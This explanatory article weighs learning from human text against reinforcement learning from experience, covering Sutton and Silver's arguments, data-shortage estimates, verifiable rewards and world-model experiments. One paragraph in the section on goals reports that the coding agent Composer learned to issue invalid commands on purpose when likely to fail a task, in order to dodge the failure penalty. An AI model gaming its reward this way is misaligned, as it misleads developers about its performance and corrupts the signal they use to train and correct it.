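# Learning from experience versus learning from text: the reinforcement-learning case against imitation as the path to general AI

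## What is the difference between learning from text and learning from experience?

Large language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people wrote. In reinforcement learning (RL), an older approach, a system acts, observes the results and learns which actions bring reward. Companies that build language models now use both. Researchers disagree about which approach will produce AI that has general intelligence and exceeds human ability, and about whether such a system should start from human text at all.

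The best-known case against relying on text comes from Richard Sutton and David Silver. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning. Silver, his former student, led the work on the Go program AlphaGo at DeepMind. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities, but that imitation "in isolation" will probably not surpass them across many important subjects. Each man now runs a company founded on that view. Silver's, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describes the planned agent with the words "No pre-training. No imitation." Sutton left the startup Keen Technologies in July 2026 to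 found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He is more open to starting with prior knowledge than Silver's investors are. On Sequoia's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", although they have mostly been enemies in the history of AI.

The critics include Andrej Karpathy, who directed AI at Tesla and has worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviewed both Sutton and Karpathy in the autumn of 2025. Neither opposes reinforcement learning, but both think that text gives an agent a good prior, meaning knowledge it has before it starts to learn from experience, and that trial and error makes no progress without one.

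### Next-token prediction

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first phase of its training, a neural network works through a vast body of mostly human text and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Given "The capital of France is", the network computes a probability for every token it knows. The training program then looks up the token that actually comes next in the document and computes a loss, a measure of how bad the prediction was:

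loss = −log p(actual next token)

If the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss (using natural logarithms) would be 0.69. At 0.9 it would be 0.11, and at 0.01 it would be 4.6, so the loss is large when the network is confidently wrong. Gradient descent then shifts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Nobody has to label the text, because every document already contains the right answer at every position.

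A prediction is "right" here only in the sense that it matches what the writer wrote. A network gets the lowest average loss when its probabilities match how often writers choose each continuation, so if seven in ten writers finish a certain sentence with a falsehood, the best prediction gives that falsehood a probability of 0.7. Pretraining is therefore a kind of imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce recorded behaviour. Pretraining produces a base model, which writes by drawing a token from its own probabilities, adding it to the text and predicting again.

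In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), Karpathy says that a network pretrained to imitate text picks up both knowledge and general procedures for finding and continuing patterns, and he considers the procedures more valuable. One such procedure is in-context learning, in which a model's behaviour changes in response to its input while its weights stay the same. For example, a model that has just read three invented words with their translations can use them in its next sentence. Its memory of the training text is much vaguer. Patel estimated that one version of Llama 3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each of the 15 trillion tokens it trained on. Karpathy calls such knowledge a "hazy recollection" of the internet and compares the text in the model's input to working memory.

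### The reinforcement-learning loop

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called an agent, and the world it acts in is called the environment, which may be a kitchen, a simulated robot arm, a chessboard or a web browser. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a single number, and chooses an action. The environment then produces the next observation and reward. The agent's experience is this continuing sequence of observations, actions and rewards. Sutton, in the lecture slides *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, suggests picturing a step as about a tenth of a second. He does not count supervised learning (learning from examples that come with the right answer, as next-token prediction does) as learning from experience, because it needs special training data.

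The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time, and not just at the next step. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), expresses this as the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward and r₂ is the one after it. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full at the next step and about 0.35 ten steps after that. With γ at 1, rewards are not discounted.

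A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. Formally, it gives the probability of each action in each state, where a state is the agent's summary of its present situation. A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from a state if it keeps following its policy. A world model predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action, so the agent can plan by comparing the likely results of several actions before taking one. Many RL systems have no world model, but in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton lists it as a necessary part of his ideal agent, along with a policy, a value function and perception, which turns raw observations into a state. He answers the worry that a reward of one number per step carries too little information to teach an agent much by saying that the world model learns from everything the agent observes.

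Reward often comes late. A chess player may make forty moves and receive a single reward, for the win, with nothing to show which of the forty deserved it. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton published in 1988, deals with this by correcting each estimate with the help of the next one. After every step the algorithm compares the value it had given to the old state with the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the new state. It then moves the old value part of the way towards that sum:

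new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the value of the old state, V(s′) is the value of the new one, r is the reward, and α is the step size, which sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose values represent the chance of winning and the agent's current position has a value of 0.5. The agent moves, the opponent replies, and the new position has a value of 0.7. There is no reward yet, γ is 1 and α is 0.1. The term in brackets is 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the old position's value becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.52.

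The agent has therefore learned something about the earlier position before the game is decided. If the position before that one was also valued at 0.5, the agent will compare it with 0.52 the next time a game passes through both, and raise it to 0.502. When a move wins the game and brings a reward of 1, the value of the last position rises from, say, 0.5 to 0.55, and over many games the increase spreads back towards the opening.

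The same difference can also train the policy, so an early step toward a distant goal can be reinforced long before the goal is reached. In Sutton's example, capturing an opponent's piece is not the goal, but it raises the predicted chance of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move. He thinks the founder of a company, whose payoff may be ten years away, learns from signs of progress in the same way. The method depends on accurate estimates. An agent that overrates captured pieces will keep making bad captures until it has lost enough games to lower the estimate.

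Games also allow self-play, in which an agent plays against copies or past versions of itself. The agent never runs out of games, and its opponent improves as fast as it does. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon reached master level in the early 1990s by combining self-play with temporal-difference learning. Silver's AlphaGo Zero later learned Go starting from random weights, without any human games.

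The two methods use the same chess position differently. Next-token prediction takes the record of a game and raises the probability of the move that the human player made, even if that move lost. An RL agent has no such record, so it has to try a move and play on. The result shows how that move turned out, but not which move would have been best. Text gives more information per example, and learning from it is safer because a network can't damage anything by reading documents. But the documents stay the same as the network improves, whereas an RL agent generates new data as it improves, because it reaches positions that a weaker agent never saw. Silver and Sutton acknowledge in a footnote that the two sources are not perfectly separate, since a dog learns entirely from experience, but people are part of that experience.

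### How language models combine the two

Karpathy (2025) writes in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that by the start of 2025 the laboratories had settled on a three-stage recipe: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Supervised fine-tuning is still imitation, but of better-chosen text. People write good answers to sample requests, and the network learns to predict those answers token by token, with the same loss as in pretraining.

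With RLHF, the model begins to learn from its own output. It produces several answers to a request, a person picks the best, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict such choices. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy, the text so far is the observation, each new token is an action, and the score is the reward.

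During 2025 a further stage became standard, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check replaces human judgement. The model works on a mathematics problem with a known answer, or writes a program that has to pass unit tests (small automatic checks that code does what it should). In the simplest version, it receives 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* pairs this stage with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group average. If two attempts in eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. After some rescaling, the update makes the tokens of the successes more likely and those of the failures less likely. GRPO uses the group average in place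 of a value function.

A preference reward measures how an answer looks to a rater, while a verifiable reward measures whether it passes a test. A rater who compares two programs by eye may prefer the tidier one even if it crashes, and is unlikely to reward a method without seeing its point. A unit test checks what the program does, regardless of how it looks or whether anyone understands the method. But it covers only what its author thought to test, and no such test exists for some tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence. Silver and Sutton use a wider term, grounded reward, for any reward that measures what an action brought about rather than what a person expected it to bring about. If an AI tutor teaches someone Spanish, the learner's exam results would be a grounded reward.

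Reinforcement learning (RL) now makes up a larger share of training. Karpathy writes that fine-tuning and RLHF were short stages, whereas verifiable rewards allow much longer runs, and that in 2025 these runs used computing power the laboratories had originally meant for pretraining. Models stayed about the same size but received more RL. Raschka still calls pretraining the required foundation for everything else. "Trained on text" therefore describes how a 2026 model's training begins but only part of what shapes the model, so an argument against pure imitation does not necessarily apply to it. The added RL does not satisfy Sutton, because nearly all of it happens before release. He wants continual learning throughout an agent's working life, and he objects on Sequoia's podcast that a language model's weights never change once it is in use.

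### Three eras

Silver and Sutton divide these methods into three eras, which they place on a sketched curve of how much of the field's effort and computation goes into RL. In the era of simulation, agents learned in games and simulators. They equalled or beat people at backgammon, Go, chess, poker, Atari games and StarCraft II, and RL also proved useful for tasks such as cooling data centres. These were closed problems, each with one exactly defined reward. The agents' success did not extend to open-ended real-world problems, where the right reward is seldom obvious.

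The era of human data got around that obstacle because text contains examples of an enormous variety of tasks. One model could write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents, and most of the field turned away from learning by experience. Silver and Sutton argue that this gave up an agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, had that ability and found new strategies in chess and Go. The era of experience, which they called imminent in April 2025, is supposed to recover it while keeping the wide range of tasks.

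This history has an argument built into it, and other versions exist. In his older slides, Sutton himself describes experience gaining ground more steadily, over seven decades. Karpathy, who was at OpenAI when it trained agents on games, told Patel that the whole enterprise had been "a misstep". His own project there, an agent that operated web pages with keyboard and mouse, came far too early, because an agent that presses keys at random almost never earns a reward and so has nothing to learn from. He says agents of that kind work better now because their builders start from a language model. The share of reinforcement learning grew during 2025, as Silver and Sutton had predicted, but it grew in models that had first learned from text, so it does not settle which history is right.

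## Why would models trained on human text reach a limit?

Silver and Sutton's history is right only if there is a limit to what a model can learn from text. They and Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder at Oak Lab, give several reasons to expect one. Developers are running out of text, text by definition doesn't contain discoveries no one has made yet, methods built on human knowledge have been outperformed before, and the world is too big for any fixed body of data to cover. These reasons don't all support the same conclusion, and some have much better evidence than others.

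### How much text is left

According to Silver and Sutton, AI developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the high-quality data that could still improve a strong model. The best-known estimate of the total comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, or some 240 trillion English words, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. They expected the largest training runs to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, still quotes that range.

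The same group's earlier forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), was too pessimistic. It predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than books and scientific papers can, which multiplied the estimated stock of good text by about five. They also found that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied the effective stock by another two to five. The 300 trillion therefore includes repeated uses of the same text, and the number of different tokens is perhaps 60 to 150 trillion.

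Developers with more computing power want more text. Training a standard network takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. For a fixed amount of computation, about 20 tokens per weight gives the best results. The total is then about 0.3 × D², so a developer with four times the computing power wants twice as much text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of about four times a year in pretraining compute, against 3% a year in web text. Meta's Llama 4 Scout trained on 40 trillion tokens in 2025, according to Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). If compute kept growing fourfold each year, the text wanted would double each year and reach 320 trillion tokens in 2028.

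Published figures have not followed that curve. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V4 models on a little over 32 trillion tokens. The leading American companies no longer publish the size of their training data, and some of the computing power meant for pretraining has gone to RL. But models like V4-Pro need more text than the rule of 20 suggests, because they use only some of their weights for each token (49 billion of 1.6 trillion for V4-Pro). Nesov estimates that a model this sparse learns most efficiently from about 240 tokens per active weight, which would come to 400 trillion tokens for the largest one that 2026 hardware could train.

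Developers can get more out of the same text. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes through a dataset are nearly as good as fresh text, after which the gains fall off quickly. With more passes, a network starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Kim and colleagues, using only 200 million tokens, counteracted this by pulling the network's weights towards zero about 30 times as strongly as usual, then averaged the predictions of several separately trained networks. They estimate that standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also trained networks on copies of the text with random tokens hidden, which they estimate was as good as having 1.3 times as much text.

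These methods lower the limit on the loss but do not remove it. Kim and colleagues calculated that, with their 200 million training tokens, the loss would get no lower than 3.43 for an infinitely large network and 3.27 for an unlimited number of smaller networks averaged together. Llama 4 Scout was trained on 200,000 times as much data, so the size of the saving at that scale is an extrapolation.

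Developers also generate text to train on. Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens, and a supplier produced more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for its training data, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026)). Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that synthetic text can make up for a shortage of real text in pretraining. Mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real text. In September 2026, *It's All Training* (2026) reported a more favourable result, in which a model trained only on synthetic text beat the same model trained on web data by more than ten points. That model had 600 million weights, and V4-Pro is over 2,000 times larger.

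The shortage is real, although estimates of when it will arrive keep changing. Villalobos and colleagues do not expect it to stop progress. They calculate that training larger models on the same text could bring gains equivalent to about a hundred times more computing power before levelling off, and they expect developers to find ways round the limit by then. Learning from experience is one way to do so.

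### Discoveries that nobody has written down

Human text contains only what people have already thought, however much of it there is. Silver and Sutton point out that it does not include new theorems, technologies or scientific breakthroughs. They suggest that a model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses and testing them. Silver and Sutton argue that a model that cannot test its ideas against the world becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

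A model that learned from documents can still reach results that no document contains. If it has learned how to multiply, it can multiply two numbers whose product nobody has ever written down. Theorems follow from axioms that are already in print, and systems combining text with RL proved several famous open conjectures in 2026. Sutton treats mathematics as a special case. He told Patel that working out the consequences of assumptions is a matter of computation, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". So the objection is strongest in subjects like medicine, where no amount of reasoning from old papers will reliably reveal a new drug's side effects, and somebody has to give the drug to patients to find out. That is a good reason to give a model access to experimental results, but not to keep the old papers from it.

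Imitation also doesn't limit a model to the level of any one person it imitates. Suppose a chess model learns from the games of club players, and in one position seven in ten of them find the best move while the other three each make a different mistake. A model that picks moves in those proportions will play like a typical member, but one that always picks the most likely move will find the best move every time. If most positions are like this one, the second model can beat everyone in the club. A language model can also combine knowledge from more fields than any one person knows, because its training text covers subjects as different as contract law, organic chemistry and Portuguese grammar.

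Choosing the most common answer doesn't correct errors that most people make. If seven in ten club players fall for a trap, a model that picks their likeliest move will make the same mistake every time. In Silver and Sutton's example from 5,000 years ago, nearly everybody shared the error, so a vote could not have corrected it.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use ever more computation have beaten methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of the problem. In chess, most researchers tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, but the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, with programs that combined search with a value function learned through self-play.

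His other two cases are speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, some entrants built knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract into their systems. They lost to statistical models that did far more computation, and neural networks later took the same approach further. In computer vision, researchers used to write programs that looked for edges or cylinders. Modern neural networks have very little such human knowledge built in and perform much better.

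Sutton sees the same sequence each time. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which helps in the short term and pleases them. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search and learning instead. He attributes this to the falling price of computation, which makes far more of it available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. He wants "agents that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

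Language models are hard to place in this history. Patel observed that people use the essay to justify scaling them up, since pretraining is the one method they know that can turn enormous amounts of computation into knowledge of the world. The essay's own cases give this reading some support. The winning speech systems learned from huge sets of recordings of people, and language models likewise learn grammar from human text instead of rules written by hand. In both speech and vision, systems that learned beat systems that relied on hand-built knowledge. But only in the board games did a system that learned from its own experience beat one that learned from human examples.

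Sutton argues that text is human knowledge, however a network takes it in. In 2025 he told Patel that language models scale with computation only "up to the limits of the Internet", and that if agents learning from experience overtake them, it will be another instance of the bitter lesson. On Sequoia's podcast in 2026 he called language models a positive example of the lesson because the internet let developers use far more computation than before, but also a negative one because the internet is finite and will eventually hold them back. The negative example depends on the shortage of data, so the history behind the bitter lesson is not separate evidence that language models will level off.

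Patel asked Sutton why an agent could not start as a language model and then learn from experience. Sutton agreed that nothing rules this out in principle, but said that "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad". He suspects that researchers become attached to the human knowledge and lose to researchers who don't, though he calls this speculation. If he is right, the problem is how researchers behave, and a laboratory would avoid it by moving its effort to RL early enough. He also told Patel that the bitter lesson is an observation about one 70-year period and need not hold for the next 70 years.

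### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and his colleagues in Alberta have discussed the big world hypothesis for five or ten years, and Javed wrote it up as a paper. It holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it. Sutton thinks this is obvious, because the world contains many other agents. An agent can't hold a complete model of the world, so its policy and predictions have to be approximations, often crude ones. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, and nobody can know that part in advance, so the agent has to keep learning when it gets there.

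Patel asked whether an agent could pick up as much on the job as a new employee does, including how the company works and what its clients prefer, and Sutton answered with this hypothesis. He said people become useful at work by encountering their own part of the world and learning what the particular people around them like, "as opposed to what average people like", knowledge that no training set could have included.

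If the hypothesis is true, it is a reason not to freeze any agent. A program that learned entirely by RL and then stopped learning would have the same problem as a language model with fixed weights. The hypothesis has no bearing on how an agent should begin learning.

Sutton rejects synthetic data, which he called "a big mistake" when Sonya Huang, one of Sequoia's two interviewers, suggested it as a way past the limits of the internet. He said any program that generates data describes a small world and will be wrong about the real one. It can't reproduce what another person is thinking, or the wear in a particular robot's motors. Javed objected that people have to decide which synthetic data is worth having. Huang replied that developers can use the loss curve to see which dataset gives the better model. Javed asked who would generate the data if all the engineers went on holiday. To train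 a drone to navigate by echolocation, as a bat does, a company would first have to hire experts who knew what data the drone needed, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights.

Huang then said that, as she understood it, many of the newer self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and then adapt the system to real roads, and that this has worked well. Javed asked how many engineers it took to build the simulator. They would have had to put a system on the road, find where the simulation differed from reality, correct it and try again. He doesn't object to simulation, but he wants the agent to do this work itself, by learning a simulator from its own experience and correcting it when a prediction fails.

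Javed concedes that the method can work. Stanford HAI reports that autonomous vehicles have reached mass-scale deployment with promising early safety records. But he disputes that it can work for every problem, since each one needs a large team. That depends on the cost of engineering, which could fall considerably as AI systems get better at writing software.

Silver and Sutton object specifically to static ways of generating data, which they expect a model to outgrow soon. Rephrasing web pages may well be one of these. But a model can also write solutions to problems and train on the ones that pass a proof checker or unit test. As the model improves, it solves harder problems, so its training data improves too, as long as harder problems are available. People still have to write the checker, but they no longer have to judge each example.

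This procedure is very close to reinforcement learning. In the simplest RL method for a language model, the update for each attempt is

reward × gradient of log p(attempt)

If a correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the model becomes more likely to repeat its correct attempts, and the wrong ones have no effect. Training the model to predict the next token in those correct attempts has the same result. Silver and Sutton would call the attempts experience, and a language-model developer might call them synthetic data, so part of the dispute is about terminology. The substantive disagreement is about tasks where no program can check the result, such as guessing what an investor is thinking.

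### Has progress slowed?

In April 2025 Silver and Sutton wrote that progress "driven solely by supervised learning from human data is demonstrably slowing", but they cited no measurement. Progress in AI as a whole has not slowed since. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, scores rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in one year, according to Analytics Drift's *The Stanford AI Index 2026 Is Out* (2026).

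These results don't contradict Silver and Sutton's claim, however, because it concerns progress driven "solely" by imitation, and the models behind the results also went through a great deal of RL after pretraining. Their progress is roughly what Silver and Sutton predicted would happen once models learned from experience too. It is evidence against the view that the slowdown meant systems built on text were close to their limit. A direct test would compare successive base models before any RL, but the leading companies publish too little for outsiders to do that.

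### What "supersede" could mean

The prediction that experience will supersede human text can mean that models will still train on text first, but most of the training effort will go into learning from experience. Many critics accept this version. Patel told Sutton that supporters of language models also expect the overwhelming share of future computation to go into learning from experience. A shortage of text would give developers another reason to make this shift.

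It can also mean that an agent's weights keep changing while people use it. The big world hypothesis supports learning from experience in this sense, which Javed considers the one big disagreement with the rest of the field. "We can do as much pre-training as we want," he said on Sequoia's podcast, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards.

Learning from experience can also mean dropping human text altogether, as Ineffable Intelligence's investors say the company will. The shortage of text, the missing discoveries and the size of the world justify adding something to text but not dropping it. The case for dropping it rests on Sutton's claim that researchers who start from human knowledge get stuck there. He also expects text to become unnecessary once one agent has learned enough, because developers can then copy it and let the copies keep learning instead of paying to train each new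 system on internet text. That first agent could still have started with text.

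## Do language models lack goals, ground truth and the ability to keep learning?

Sutton has another objection to starting with a language model, and it would apply even if the supply of text were endless. He thinks that a language model contains no knowledge of the kind an agent could build on. His argument in the September 2025 interview with Patel has five steps:

1. Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Sutton takes this definition from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI.
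2. Predicting the next token changes nothing in the world, so it isn't a goal, and a language model has no other.
3. Without a goal, nothing the model says is right or wrong.
4. Without a right answer there is no ground truth. Prior knowledge is an initial belief about the truth, so a language model can't have any.
5. A system learns only if surprise changes it. An unexpected reply from a user leaves a language model as it was, so the model doesn't learn.

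Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, found the underlying hypothesis reasonable: an agent of a different design that learns continually from the real world might do better. But he thought Sutton used words in ways that didn't match their usual meaning. He also accused Sutton of a form of essentialism, which holds that language models can never do something because they lack some property, even after someone points to models that do it and often have the property too.

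Someone who objects to Sutton's wording and calls any system that can prove theorems intelligent has rejected his definition of intelligence, but hasn't shown that the system has goals. A more direct reply is that language models do have goals, ground truth and the ability to keep learning. The evidence differs for each of these properties.

### Goals

Sutton is right that pretraining doesn't give a language model a goal, by which he means a result that the system brings about in the world. When a network predicts the next word of a document, that word is already written and the prediction can't affect it, whereas a chess move affects what the player sees next. Patel replied that next-token prediction is itself the goal, but he was using "goal" to mean any quantity that training improves.

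Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a language model a reward that depends on what it writes. Sutton told Patel that in reinforcement learning the right thing to do is whatever gets reward, so by that standard a model trained this way has right and wrong answers. This holds even though engineers chose the reward, because Sutton calls the reward function arbitrary. He says that for a chess program it is winning, and for a squirrel it may have to do with nuts.

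Patel pointed out that a language model had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and so seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton agreed, but only for mathematics, which he considered a special case. On Sequoia's podcast, he explained that mathematics and board games are different because a program's designers already know what each action will do. In Go, they know which position follows each move. In Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, they know how each step changes what remains to be proved. The program can therefore plan without first learning how its world works.

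That is a real difference, but it concerns the world model and not the goal. An agent can have a reward in a world whose rules nobody has written down. Tab, a model in the code editor Cursor, predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it on those choices. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

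0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to show one only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. No axioms settle what a programmer will accept, and the model has to learn it from what programmers do. The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than the version before it, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company at first discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because this let it escape the penalty for failing. This behavior is hard to explain as imitation of human text. In Sutton's sense, Composer had a goal, though not quite the one its developers intended.

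Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* answers the objection that such a model is still a next-token predictor underneath, whatever its developers add later, by comparing AI to the brain. Evolution gave people ways of learning rather than a set of facts, and the most powerful way is predicting what comes next. AI companies did the same with their networks. If the comparison holds, training by prediction can't rule out goals, since people have them. It doesn't supply goals either, so a base model that has had no reinforcement learning still fails Sutton's test.

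### Ground truth

The argument about ground truth depends on the argument about goals. Pretraining does have a right answer, the actual next token, but Sutton objects that the model learns from it what to say and not what the world will do in response.

But once a later stage of training supplies a reward, the probabilities that the model learned from text become beliefs that can be tested against that reward. Suppose a base model solves a problem in two attempts out of eight. It already gives correct solutions a probability of roughly a quarter, and reinforcement learning can raise that figure. Training on text gave the model this prior knowledge even though there was no reward at that stage.

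Sutton himself told Patel something similar. He said that in reinforcement learning, people can give the agent knowledge about the right thing to do, because the agent can then check it. His argument therefore rules out a prior only in a system that never gets a goal. It leaves open whether text makes a good prior, which only experiments on trained agents can settle.

### Predicting what people say and predicting what happens

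Patel suggested that language models have the best world models anyone has built. Sutton disagreed because a world model predicts what will happen, whereas a language model predicts what a person would say. He argued that language models copy people, who do have a model of the world.

Some human text describes actions and their results, including repair manuals, game records and logs of computer sessions. In a log, the text that follows a command is what the computer printed. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that although next-token prediction doesn't aim to capture how an environment behaves, the training text is full of actions and their consequences. Further training on records of interaction improves a model's predictions of those consequences.

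Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured how far each kind of training gets. They used five environments that communicate in text: household tasks, science experiments, adventure games, a mock online shop and a collection of software tools. A language model read the record of an interaction up to some point, along with the agent's next action, and had to write what the environment would answer and whether the agent had completed its task. The answer counted as correct only if it matched the real one exactly. The researchers tested commercial models with no examples and then with three examples in the prompt. They also trained two small open models on records of agents at work, 40,000 for each of the first three environments and more for the other two. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the small models:

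| Environment | Claude, no examples | Claude, three examples | Qwen, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | 57% | 73% | 99% |
| Adventure games (TextWorld) | 18% | 49% | 71% |
| Online shop (WebShop) | 59% | 57% | 79% |
| Software tools (StableToolBench) | 0% | 0% | 49% |

Claude's scores without examples are far too high for a system that can predict only human conversation. They also understate what it can do, because a correct description in different words counts as wrong. But they don't isolate the effect of learning from text, because Claude was also trained with reinforcement learning. The scores after training show that a language model can learn in great detail how an environment responds, at least when the environment is simple. In the household and science tasks, the model also received a full description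 of the starting state, including things the agent couldn't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer.

A long run of correct predictions is more useful than a single one, so Li and colleagues let agents carry out whole tasks inside the trained model and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. In the household tasks, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as agents that worked in the real environment from the start. The figure was above 90% for the science tasks and the games, but only 67% for the shop, where the model had to generate the search results itself. When the researchers gave the model real search results to start from, the figure for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

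The trained model also helped agents decide what to do. A purchase in the shop is final, so the researchers had agents simulate it first and buy only if the model predicted success. With up to four such checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29% to 34% and GPT-5's from 51% to 54%. Sutton claimed on Sequoia's podcast in 2026 that nobody in the field had yet learned a model and then planned with it, though he expected someone to find a counterexample. This result is a modest one, because the agents checked only one step ahead. It does not contradict Javed's narrower claim that no system plans with abstractions it discovered for itself, as an athlete does with a movement they have privately named.

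Later work has extended the approach to the everyday software that agents use. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team, describes models trained on more than 10 million records of interaction with terminals, web browsers, Android phones and four other kinds of digital environment. In one example, an agent runs a Python script, and the model predicts from the array sizes that the computer will run out of memory, then writes the error message. The team also used the model as a practice environment for agents. It could make the practice harder on request, for instance by returning only part of a result so that the agent had to ask for the rest. Agents improved more with this practice than with training in real environments alone.

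The Qwen models write out their reasoning before they predict. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that predicting the next state without this reasoning works in simple environments but fails when the result takes several steps to work out. To predict what a program will print, for example, a model has to follow the program through its branches and loops.

An experiment on planets also supports Sutton's doubts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). To test whether it had also learned the law of gravity, which Newton worked out from the orbits Kepler had described, they trained it a little further to output the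 force on each planet, then had a program search for the formula that best fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five groups of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

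Vafa and colleagues saw something similar in the board game Othello. Their networks nearly always proposed legal moves. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the incorrect board often allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept only as much information about the board as it needed to predict the next move.

These networks were not trained on human writing. The orbit network learned from a record of what happened, which is the kind of thing Sutton says a world model should predict. Its failure shows that accurate prediction is poor evidence of understanding, whether a system learns from text or from its own experience. An agent that can act has an advantage because it can try things that never occur in the record, but it could also learn shortcuts that work only in the situations it has encountered.

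Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the design of the network. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead, and added noise to the training data to keep small errors from building up. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. It represented Newton's forces only after they restricted it to the most recent positions. Over short intervals, a planet's next position depends only on its present position and the one before, so a network restricted in this way has to compute the force, instead of extending the curve of the orbit from a longer series of positions.

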